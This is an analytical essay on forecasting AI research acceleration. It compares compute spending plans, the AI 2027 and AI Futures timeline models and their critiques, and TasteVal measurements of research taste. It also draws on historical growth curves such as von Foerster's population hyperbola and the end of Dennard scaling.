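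The argument could still hold, because spending in 2026 partly reflects decisions from 2025. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When demand exceeded those bookings in the third quarter of 2026, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. If lead times are slowing investment, the effect should appear in new orders before it appears in spending.

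Money may also become a limit. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology companies made $230 billion of capital expenditures in that quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. To repeat that growth, they would have to spend at a rate of $2 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2027. Analysts expected well over $1 trillion for all of 2027, and four of the five companies were already investing more than their operations brought in.

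### Recalculating with the plans of 2026

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses spending projections from September 2025, and OpenAI has revised its plans several times since. In February 2026 it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030 (Business Standard, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*, 2026). By July, Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* put the figure at around $750 billion. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) cites a company presentation from the same month that gave $856 billion, although that figure includes infrastructure and may not cover the same costs.

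The formula needs growth rates, so these totals can't be used in it directly. If OpenAI spent 43% more in every year of the plan, compute would jump once by about half a doubling and then grow at the originally planned rate. The horizon would also gain a single extra half-doubling, but its growth would slow just as much.

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives a more useful breakdown by year. It reports projections from early 2026 that OpenAI would spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027, and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Spending would therefore double in 2027. If the total starts with 2026, about $343 billion remains for 2028 through 2030, which implies growth of only about 1.3-fold a year after 2027.

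A generous version of the July plan assumes that training keeps the same share of the larger total and that all the extra money arrives after 2027. Spending then grows about 1.5-fold a year. The next table converts both rates into horizon doubling times, assuming that the horizon grows as fast as research compute and that training spending tracks research compute. The 1.4-fold improvement in what a dollar buys is only illustrative.

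| Plan | Yearly spending growth after 2027 | Doubling time if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year | Doubling time if prices stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.3-fold | 14 months | 31 months |
| July 2026, generous version | 1.5-fold | 11 months | 20 months |

Under the higher plan, the slowdown is smaller but still occurs. The price of compute matters at least as much, and Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that it improves steadily looks doubtful for 2026. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* reports that spot prices for renting compute had risen more than 40% since February, and that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the spot price. Some of the increase in spending therefore went to higher prices and not to more compute.

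OpenAI may also have spent some of the extra money early. Its spending sped up in the second half of 2026, and it expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year, about 80% more than it had forecast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). If the five-year total stays the same, spending more in 2026 leaves less for later years and makes the slowdown steeper. OpenAI was still trying to close a funding round that it had scaled back to $20 billion.

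Total spending is only a rough guide to research compute, because companies also use compute to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving fell from at most 44% of Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, which covers training, research and internal use, grew about fivefold while the total grew less than fourfold. Dwarkesh thinks the share of OpenAI's compute used for serving rose from about a quarter in 2024 to around half. If so, the same growth in total spending would imply faster growth in research input at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

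### A slowdown with AI labour included

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also assumes that compute growth will fall, from 2.6-fold a year until 2029 to 2-fold in 2030 and gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Human staff double each year until 2029 and then grow 10% a year. The model nevertheless has a median forecast of 99% automation of AI research in 2032, because it counts the work that AI systems take over:

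$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} K^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is human labour, $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and compute contribute. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human work.

In the middle of METR's parameter ranges, $\alpha$ is about 0.21 and $\zeta$ about 0.69. Raising automation from 50% to 99% then multiplies the labour term's base by 50 but research output by about 2.3. Compute growing 2.6-fold a year produces the same increase in output in 15 months. If compute grew 1.25-fold a year, that increase would take more than five years. The contribution of AI labour therefore matters more to the forecast as compute growth slows.

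## Predicting a stage in which AI does the research

METR's simple model does not rely on the time horizon, but a more famous forecast does. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model that extends METR's trend. The group's later model puts the same milestone about five years later, partly because the forecasters had assumed, without noticing, that software research never gets harder.

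### From METR's trend to a superhuman coder

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the length such a system would need. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, put that length at ten years, and another, Nikola Jurkovic, put it at a month and a half.

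titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked through the code and published a long critique in June 2025. The critique is also the clearest account of how the model works. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and its first doubling takes 4.5 months. In the exponential branch, every later doubling takes the same time. In the superexponential branch, each takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave these two branches roughly equal weight and left a small remainder for growth that slows.

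The model then adds a speed-up for AI's help with research. Let $p$ be the progress made so far, counted in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and let $p_f$ be the progress needed for a superhuman coder. The speed of algorithmic research, relative to 2024, is

$$V = m_0\left(\frac{m_f}{m_0}\right)^{p/p_f}$$

where $m_0$ is the speed at the start and $m_f$ the speed once the superhuman coder exists. Lifland's middle values were about 1.1 and 8.5, so research runs 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point. The model averages $V$ with 1, because AI help does not make computing power grow faster, and gets an overall speed of about 2.

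Even the "exponential" branch therefore bends upward when plotted against the date. The superexponential branch bends both because each doubling needs less progress than the last and because progress arrives faster. Only the second reason is feedback from AI doing research. The first is a claim about how the time horizon relates to progress, and it could be true even if AI never helped with research.

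### Shrinking doublings that look like a straight line

Let the first doubling take $\tau$ months and each later one take $d$ times as long as the one before. The first $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = \tau\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}, \qquad \text{and if } d<1, \qquad t_\infty = \frac{\tau}{1-d}$$

With a first doubling of 4 months and $d = 0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The first six doublings take 18.7 months, compared with 24 at a constant pace.

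A forecaster looking back could miss that gap, large as it looks, because they don't know that the first doubling took exactly 4 months. A straight line through the first and last points of the record gives a doubling time of 3.1 months and stays within a factor of 1.4 of the true curve, well within the twofold error in METR's measurements. Over the following year, the straight line predicts 14-fold growth, while the true curve grows about 240-fold.

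The next table shows how the choice of $d$ affects a forecast that starts from 15 minutes, with a first doubling that takes 4 months and no speed-up from AI research.

| Ratio of each doubling time to the last (d) | Months to six doublings | Months to Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months of work) | Months to Lifland's threshold (10 years) | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 27 | 50 | 97 | Never |
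| 1 | 24 | 40 | 65 | Never |
| 0.95 | 21 | 32 | 45 | 80 months |
| 0.92 | 20 | 28 | 37 | 50 months |
| 0.90 | 19 | 26 | 33 | 40 months |
| 0.85 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 27 months |

Across these values of $d$, the time to six doublings varies by a factor of 1.6, while the time to Lifland's threshold varies by a factor of almost four. The effect of changing the threshold also depends on $d$. Raising the threshold from three years of work to 125 years adds 5.4 doublings, which take over 21 months at a constant pace but less than 4 months if $d$ is 0.9.

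titotal found the same ambiguity in METR's real data. Two superexponential curves, each with three fitted parameters, matched the record almost equally well. One used shrinking doublings and reached infinity by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. By drawing other curves and making plausible excuses for ignoring some of the data points, titotal could put the superhuman coder less than a year away, ten years away, or never.

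### Objections to the shape, and the reply

titotal's main complaint was that the forecasters had assumed the superexponential shape and had not derived it from anything. They had also fixed the 10% figure without giving it any uncertainty, although few numbers in the model matter more. Lifland and his colleagues answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They agreed that many curves fit the data and that their original case for this one was underdeveloped, but after more thought they wanted to give superexponential growth more weight than before.

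Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The argument depends on defining a task's length by how long humans take. On a scale of intrinsic difficulty, some tasks would always be too hard for the AI. titotal doubted the conclusion even on the human scale, because an infinite horizon would include tasks that take a person forever.

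Lifland tested the idea by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. If an ordinary coder has at least a 2% chance of finishing a task in the normal time, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed more than 80% of the time, provided the coder can recognise success. Fast enough coders would have an infinite 80% horizon as long as the chance of success per attempt never falls too close to zero.

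This is a decent argument that the line will bend eventually, but it doesn't show when. For the timing, Lifland relies on a second argument, about skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning and error correction, which carry over from one project to another. His intuition was that the bend becomes substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months, and he concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. titotal expects the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

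Whether the growth curve has begun to bend may depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that it has for software work that is easy to check. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can, in principle, continue for as long as the task requires. On many other tasks, poor judgement and unrecognised mistakes still stop AIs.

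#### A starting point that made no difference

The formula for $t_\infty$ doesn't contain the starting horizon. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. With $d = 0.9$, a 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so the first doubling would take about 16 years and the horizon would become infinite in about 160 years. This correction makes sense and, like the difficulty curve, depends on the level reached. But it leaves the forecast very sensitive to the current doubling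 time, which is hard to measure. At $d = 0.9$, an error of one month in the doubling time moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite by ten months.

#### A bug that showed up in the past

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at 0.6 times the 2024 pace, and so that research had become much faster by 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The superexponential branch also fitted METR's earlier horizons badly.

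The cause was a coding error. Lifland had meant to interpolate the amount by which the speed exceeded 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speed of 1.87 at the halfway point rather than 3.06. Fixing this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The fix also made the superexponential branch fit the past much better, though the exponential branch fit the earliest points worse. Lifland and his colleagues admit that the better fit was partly luck, since they had not checked it before publishing.

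After the forecasters made corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few of their own, their median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and their probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They defended the exercise by arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer titotal's point that readers could mistake a formalised judgement for a result from data.

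The superexponential prediction is hard to grade so far. Commenting on the group's next model, titotal judged that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year and the superexponential forecast had not. Progress on METR's measure had sped up, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, did not count this as good evidence for a superexponential, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expected to grow superexponentially. Companies had also been expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training, faster than they could sustain. He also worried that by 2027 METR would no longer be able to measure horizons long enough to tell an approach to infinity from steady growth. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours five months later.

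### The AI Futures Model

The group's second model appeared in December 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, divide the future into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until an *automated coder* can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps improving itself. The same equations apply throughout:

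1. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency: $E = C \times S$.
2. The time horizon depends on effective compute and not on the date. The first doubling of the horizon takes a certain number of tenfold increases in $E$, the next takes $d$ times as many, and so on until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder.
3. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve and reaches 100% at that level of $E$. Together with the number of human coders and the compute set aside for AI ones, this gives the amount of coding labour.
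4. Coding labour and experimental compute combine to produce experiments, $X$.
5. Experiments multiplied by research taste, $T$, give research effort, which improves software as in the Jones model:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\, T\, X$$

6. Better software raises $E$, and the cycle continues.

This separates the two kinds of acceleration that a chart of horizon against date would combine. The ratio $d$, which the group calls the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, describes how the horizon responds to effective compute. $X$ and $T$ account for AI's contribution to research.

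But the forecast still depends heavily on $d$. METR notes that changing it can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and gives this as one reason for building a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. With Kokotajlo's parameters, replacing the superexponential with an exponential delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months brings the date forward to 2030. A forecaster who rejects superexponential growth but expects the recent pace to last therefore gets almost the same date as one who accepts it.

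#### Where the extra five years came from

With Lifland's middle values, the old model's superexponential branch reached a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model reaches one in December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues divide the difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of the horizon | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
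| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The second row includes the assumption about difficulty. In the old model, AI that doubled the pace of software research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. This result again depends on Yudkowsky's assumption of constant difficulty, which was built into the model unintentionally.

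Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, and AI then makes research permanently twice as productive. Under the old assumption, efficiency now doubles every six months. In the Jones model with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, and other inputs growing as before, the speedup gradually fades because software sooner reaches levels that are harder to improve on. After one year, efficiency has grown 4-fold under the old assumption and 3-fold in the Jones model. After five years, it has grown 1,024-fold under the old assumption and 63-fold in the Jones model, compared with 32-fold without AI. In the Jones model, then, permanently doubling research productivity adds only about one extra doubling of software efficiency.

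Correcting a model can also move its forecast to an earlier date. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally put human-level AI in 2040. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, compute and algorithms both improved faster than the model projected, and updating it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### When compute limits the research

The last row of the table concerns bottlenecks. If every experiment needs a certain amount of computing, a company with unlimited AI coders and no extra chips will soon have more code than it can run. How soon depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. The AI Futures Model uses a standard formula from economics:

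$$X = \big(\alpha\, C_x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $C_x$ is experimental compute, adjusted for diminishing returns, $L$ is coding labour, and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, output has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise.

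In the next table, both inputs start at 1, and labour increases while compute stays fixed. The weight on compute is an illustrative 0.7. The second row uses the AI Futures Model's median value, $\rho = -0.155$.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 10 |
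| 1 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 4.0 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.7 | 14 | No limit |

Doubling the labour raises output by between 14% and 26%, a difference that noisy data could hide, but a hundredfold increase raises it by anything from 20% to 14-fold. Evidence from companies that changed their mix of researchers and chips only modestly would therefore be little help in predicting the output of a company with a hundred times as much labour and the same chips.

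The figures for labour also overstate what a large workforce adds. In the AI Futures Model, adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, so $L$ grows only as the square root of their number. A hundredfold rise in $L$ takes 10,000 times as many equally good coders. Even so, the group is very unsure how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, and its 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed.

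That range comes largely from asking people how research would change if human researchers had, for instance, ten times as much compute. A reader who went through the model with two of its authors pointed out that a superhuman researcher might find ways to run each experiment with less compute, which would make compute less of a bottleneck. Lifland similarly allows for companies shifting to research that needs more thought and fewer chips. These possibilities are reasons to expect a different $\alpha$ in the later stage, but they don't provide a way to estimate it.

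Bottlenecks also explain why the share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of research speed. The same reader relayed an estimate that AI already wrote more than 70% of the code at Anthropic in October 2025, but that most of it had low value. In a company survey, Anthropic's researchers reported more than doubling their productivity, but a METR study found that people overestimate how much AI tools help them. METR later visited Anthropic and looked at how fast the models improved, which is more useful here.

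### Research taste as a way around the bottleneck

Researchers with better judgement, or taste, make more progress with the same chips. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments, so doubling a researcher's taste increases progress as much as letting them run twice as many equally good experiments.

Suppose coding labour is so plentiful that more of it adds nothing, and the supply of chips is fixed. Then $X$ is constant, and effective compute grows only through software. If taste rises as $E^m$, the growth rate of software is

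$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{m-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a *taste-only singularity*. The condition is the same as $\lambda > \beta$ in the Jones model, with researchers' growing skill in place of their growing number.

Forecasts of this stage differ on whether progress accelerates or slows, and by how much. In the model that accompanied AI 2027, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. With Lifland's middle values in the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last when taste alone is improving, although 38% of his simulations still accelerate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the returns parameter $r$ directly, with a median of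 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after an initial jump. If AI labour doubles with each doubling of software and $\lambda = 1$, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last when $r$ is 1.2, 39% less when it is 3.6, and nearly three times as long when it is 0.4.

The group had little evidence for $m$ when they built the model. They assumed that AI would pass through the human range of research taste as quickly as it had passed through the human range on other measures. They also assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher, and that this relation continues beyond the best humans. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would then get about 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. No human researcher is close to that level,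 so this part of the forecast extrapolates well beyond the data.

#### The first direct measurements

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste directly. The AI model being tested reads a research problem, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on one GPU. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of GPU time. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and at least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits.

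The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the best human attempt needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model from September 2026, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models of their time, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months).

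The models' final scores, by contrast, doubled relative to the expert's every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break. The measures can diverge partly because scores usually improve slowly late in a run. If scores rise with the fourth root of compute, for example, a run that is 19% better throughout reaches any given score in half the time. A forecaster looking at the same experiments would see an acceleration in the compute multiplier but not in the final scores.

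The multiplier is the right measure for the AI Futures Model, in which taste substitutes for compute. But Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons it may not apply to research at a leading company. Their tasks can be scored quickly and reliably. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half or slightly more, though neither drop was statistically significant. The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. None of the 540 official AI submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this result is as much evidence about the tasks as about the models.

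The benchmark could also understate AI's ability. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, and a model might do better with a larger budget.

#### Putting the measurement into the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn then fed their trend into the AI Futures Model, using the parameters Kokotajlo published in August 2026. To do this, they expressed the trend per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of AI ability. The compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed it would take about 8 points.

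| | Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

These are large changes for one parameter, and Jaffe and Sherburn call them naive extrapolations. The 95% interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it includes the value Kokotajlo was already using. The new trend covers less than a year, or about three doublings. The extrapolations assume it will also hold for unmeasured kinds of taste, for much larger experiments and for AI far more capable than any that exists.

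They made a similar calculation with the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress can sustain itself if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 15.4%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, without counting taste. At one doubling per 4.6 points, taste would make experimental compute about 15% more effective per point. That passes the threshold across most of the plausible range of the model's other main parameter, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

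## Growth curves that bent: population, processor speed and S-curves

It is too early to check the forecasts of accelerating AI research, but an older forecast with similar mathematics can now be checked. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their paper in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", took its title from the date on which the curve reached infinity. The year came from the fit, and the day was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke. That date has passed, and WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* gives a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion people.

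### A hyperbola fitted to world population

Fruit flies in a jar compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people might be different, because they can communicate and form what the paper called coalitions. A larger population could then be better at solving its problems and keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, $N$:

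$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1/k} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad N(t) = \frac{C}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

They estimated the constants from 24 published figures for world population, the earliest from around the time of Christ, and got

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The data typically lay within about 7% of the curve, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. Because $k$ is almost exactly 1, the growth rate is nearly proportional to population. This is the same equation as Yudkowsky's for researchers who run on the chips they improve, with population in place of computing speed.

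The formula did well for a while. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, when demographers' estimates were repeatedly too low. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

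The next table compares the formula with what happened. The observed growth rates are approximate.

| Middle of | Population by the formula | Observed population | Yearly growth by the formula | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 29% | 0.9% |

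Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates population's visible divergence from the forecast to the late 1970s, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the forecast in 1994.

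Much of the disagreement disappears if we look at growth rate and population size separately. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) cites an estimate from the early 1970s of 3.7 billion people, increasing by 74 million a year. That is a growth rate of 2.0%, slightly above the formula's 1.8%. By 1975 the growth rate had fallen below the formula's, but population was about 10% above the formula's figure, and it took two decades of slower growth to close that gap. Someone checking only population size would have thought the forecast sound for about twenty years after its mechanism had failed.

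### Why population growth stopped accelerating

The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Better farming and medicine had raised it mainly by reducing deaths, while birth rates stayed high. Falling deaths could not keep raising growth for long, because the death rate can't fall below zero. In the early 1960s there were roughly 35 births a year per 1,000 people, so without a rise in the birth rate, growth could not have exceeded 3.5% a year even if nobody had died. Under the formula, growth passes that limit in 1998.

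Instead, the birth rate fell. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to figures in WNOZ. People had become richer and healthier, as the coalition theory would predict, but they used these gains to raise fewer children. A larger population no longer meant faster population growth. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026).

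In the 1960s, demographers pointed out a different flaw in the formula, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. The formula's doubling time, however, is always about half the time left before the singularity, so it stays above nine months until 2025. The objection proved that the curve had to fail eventually but gave almost no indication of when. Predicting the actual break would have required predicting how many children people would want.

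Von Foerster and his students were less naive than their title suggests. Their curve described what would happen if the old feedback continued, and they hoped it would not. They urged society to cut the birth rate by about half, and it has since fallen by slightly more than half.

### Fitting the hyperbola again

Refitting a curve to later data can show when the growth pattern changed. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and found that a single hyperbola, with a singularity in 2030, fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000. A much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130, fits the years before 1700 better. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the slower curve would have predicted only about 0.8 billion people today, which is too low by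 a factor of ten. Von Foerster's error was in the opposite direction.

The singularity date is also hard to determine from the data. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 using singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best-fitting exponent $k$ changed from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14, so a small change in the curve's shape could move the date by 20 years.

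Yakovenko's replacement for the singularity is a smooth peak, which he borrows from the mathematics of quantum physics:

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

With $\tau = 32$ years, his full fit has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. But the latest UN estimate is already slightly higher, and population is still growing. He fitted World Bank figures, which run a little below the UN's, so the gap is not large. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in WNOZ, population keeps growing despite low fertility because large generations are now reaching childbearing age. An equation that includes only total population cannot represent this effect.

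Thorstad uses von Foerster's forecast to warn people who expect an intelligence explosion that rapid growth often slows. This is fair as a general caution, but the case is less useful as a direct analogy. Population growth slowed when parents chose smaller families, and AI research has no obvious equivalent of that choice. AI progress could still slow for other reasons, for example if better software stopped leading to more research.

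#### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, fits a similar curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using data that go back to 10,000 BCE. An ordinary fit treats each deviation from the curve as a separate error, so a plague in one century has no effect on the next. Roodman's model makes growth itself random, so a bad century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly.

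This gave him a probability distribution for future output and a way to check how surprising each past observation was. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only a fifth of them should fall in that band if the model has the right amount of randomness, so its shocks are probably too large.

In Roodman's fit, the growth rate rises roughly as output to the power 0.55, which means that each doubling of output makes growth 46% faster. The median date for infinite output is 2047. Ignoring the shocks, these two figures imply that in 2019, the last year of his data, the economy should have been growing at

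$$\frac{1}{0.55 \times (2047 - 2019)} \approx 6.5\% \text{ a year}$$

The actual rate was about 3%, down from nearly 5% between 1950 and 1973. The model therefore predicts about twice the growth of recent decades. Because it allows large random shocks, half a century of slower growth can be attributed to bad luck, when the cause of growth may have changed. Roodman took the prediction of infinity as a sign that the model was missing something. The economist Robin Hanson interprets similar history as a series of separate exponential stages, which do not reach infinity.

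### When processors stopped getting faster

In computer chips, one growth curve bent while a closely related one continued. A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles per second in 1971, and by late 2004 the company was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz). Clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years on average. Extending that trend to 2024 gives about 670 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop processor that year peaked at 6.2 gigahertz.

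The number of transistors kept rising. The Pentium 4 had 125 million, and Apple's M1 Ultra had 114 billion in 2022, although across two joined chips. That is a doubling every 1.8 years. Moore's law held throughout if it is defined by transistor counts, but ended around 2004 if it is defined by clock speed.

The two had risen together because of a relation that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a transistor uses to switch is

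$$P = c\,V^2 f$$

where $c$ is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip produces no more heat than before. Engineers could have more transistors and higher speed in every generation without a hotter chip.

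The weak point was the voltage. A transistor is supposed to be off below a certain threshold voltage, and if the supply voltage is lowered, the threshold must be lowered too for the transistor to stay fast. But current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and the leakage rises roughly tenfold for each 0.1 volt taken off the threshold. By the mid-2000s the supply voltage was close to 1 volt, and engineers could not lower it much further. The table shows the effect of one more generation of shrinking under three conditions.

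| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, speed still rises | Voltage and speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | Unchanged |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 times | Unchanged | 0.7 times |
| Transistors per area | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Heat per area | Unchanged | 2 times | 1.4 times |

After voltage stopped falling, raising clock speeds would have doubled the heat per area in each generation. So chip makers mostly stopped raising them and used the extra transistors to add *cores*, processors that work side by side on one chip.

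More cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 16 cores finish the job 6.4 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can finish it more than 10 times as fast. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that processor performance on standard programs rose 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 but about 3.5% a year after 2015. The work of training a neural network is very easy to divide, which is one reason AI continued to benefit from extra transistors when many ordinary programs did not.

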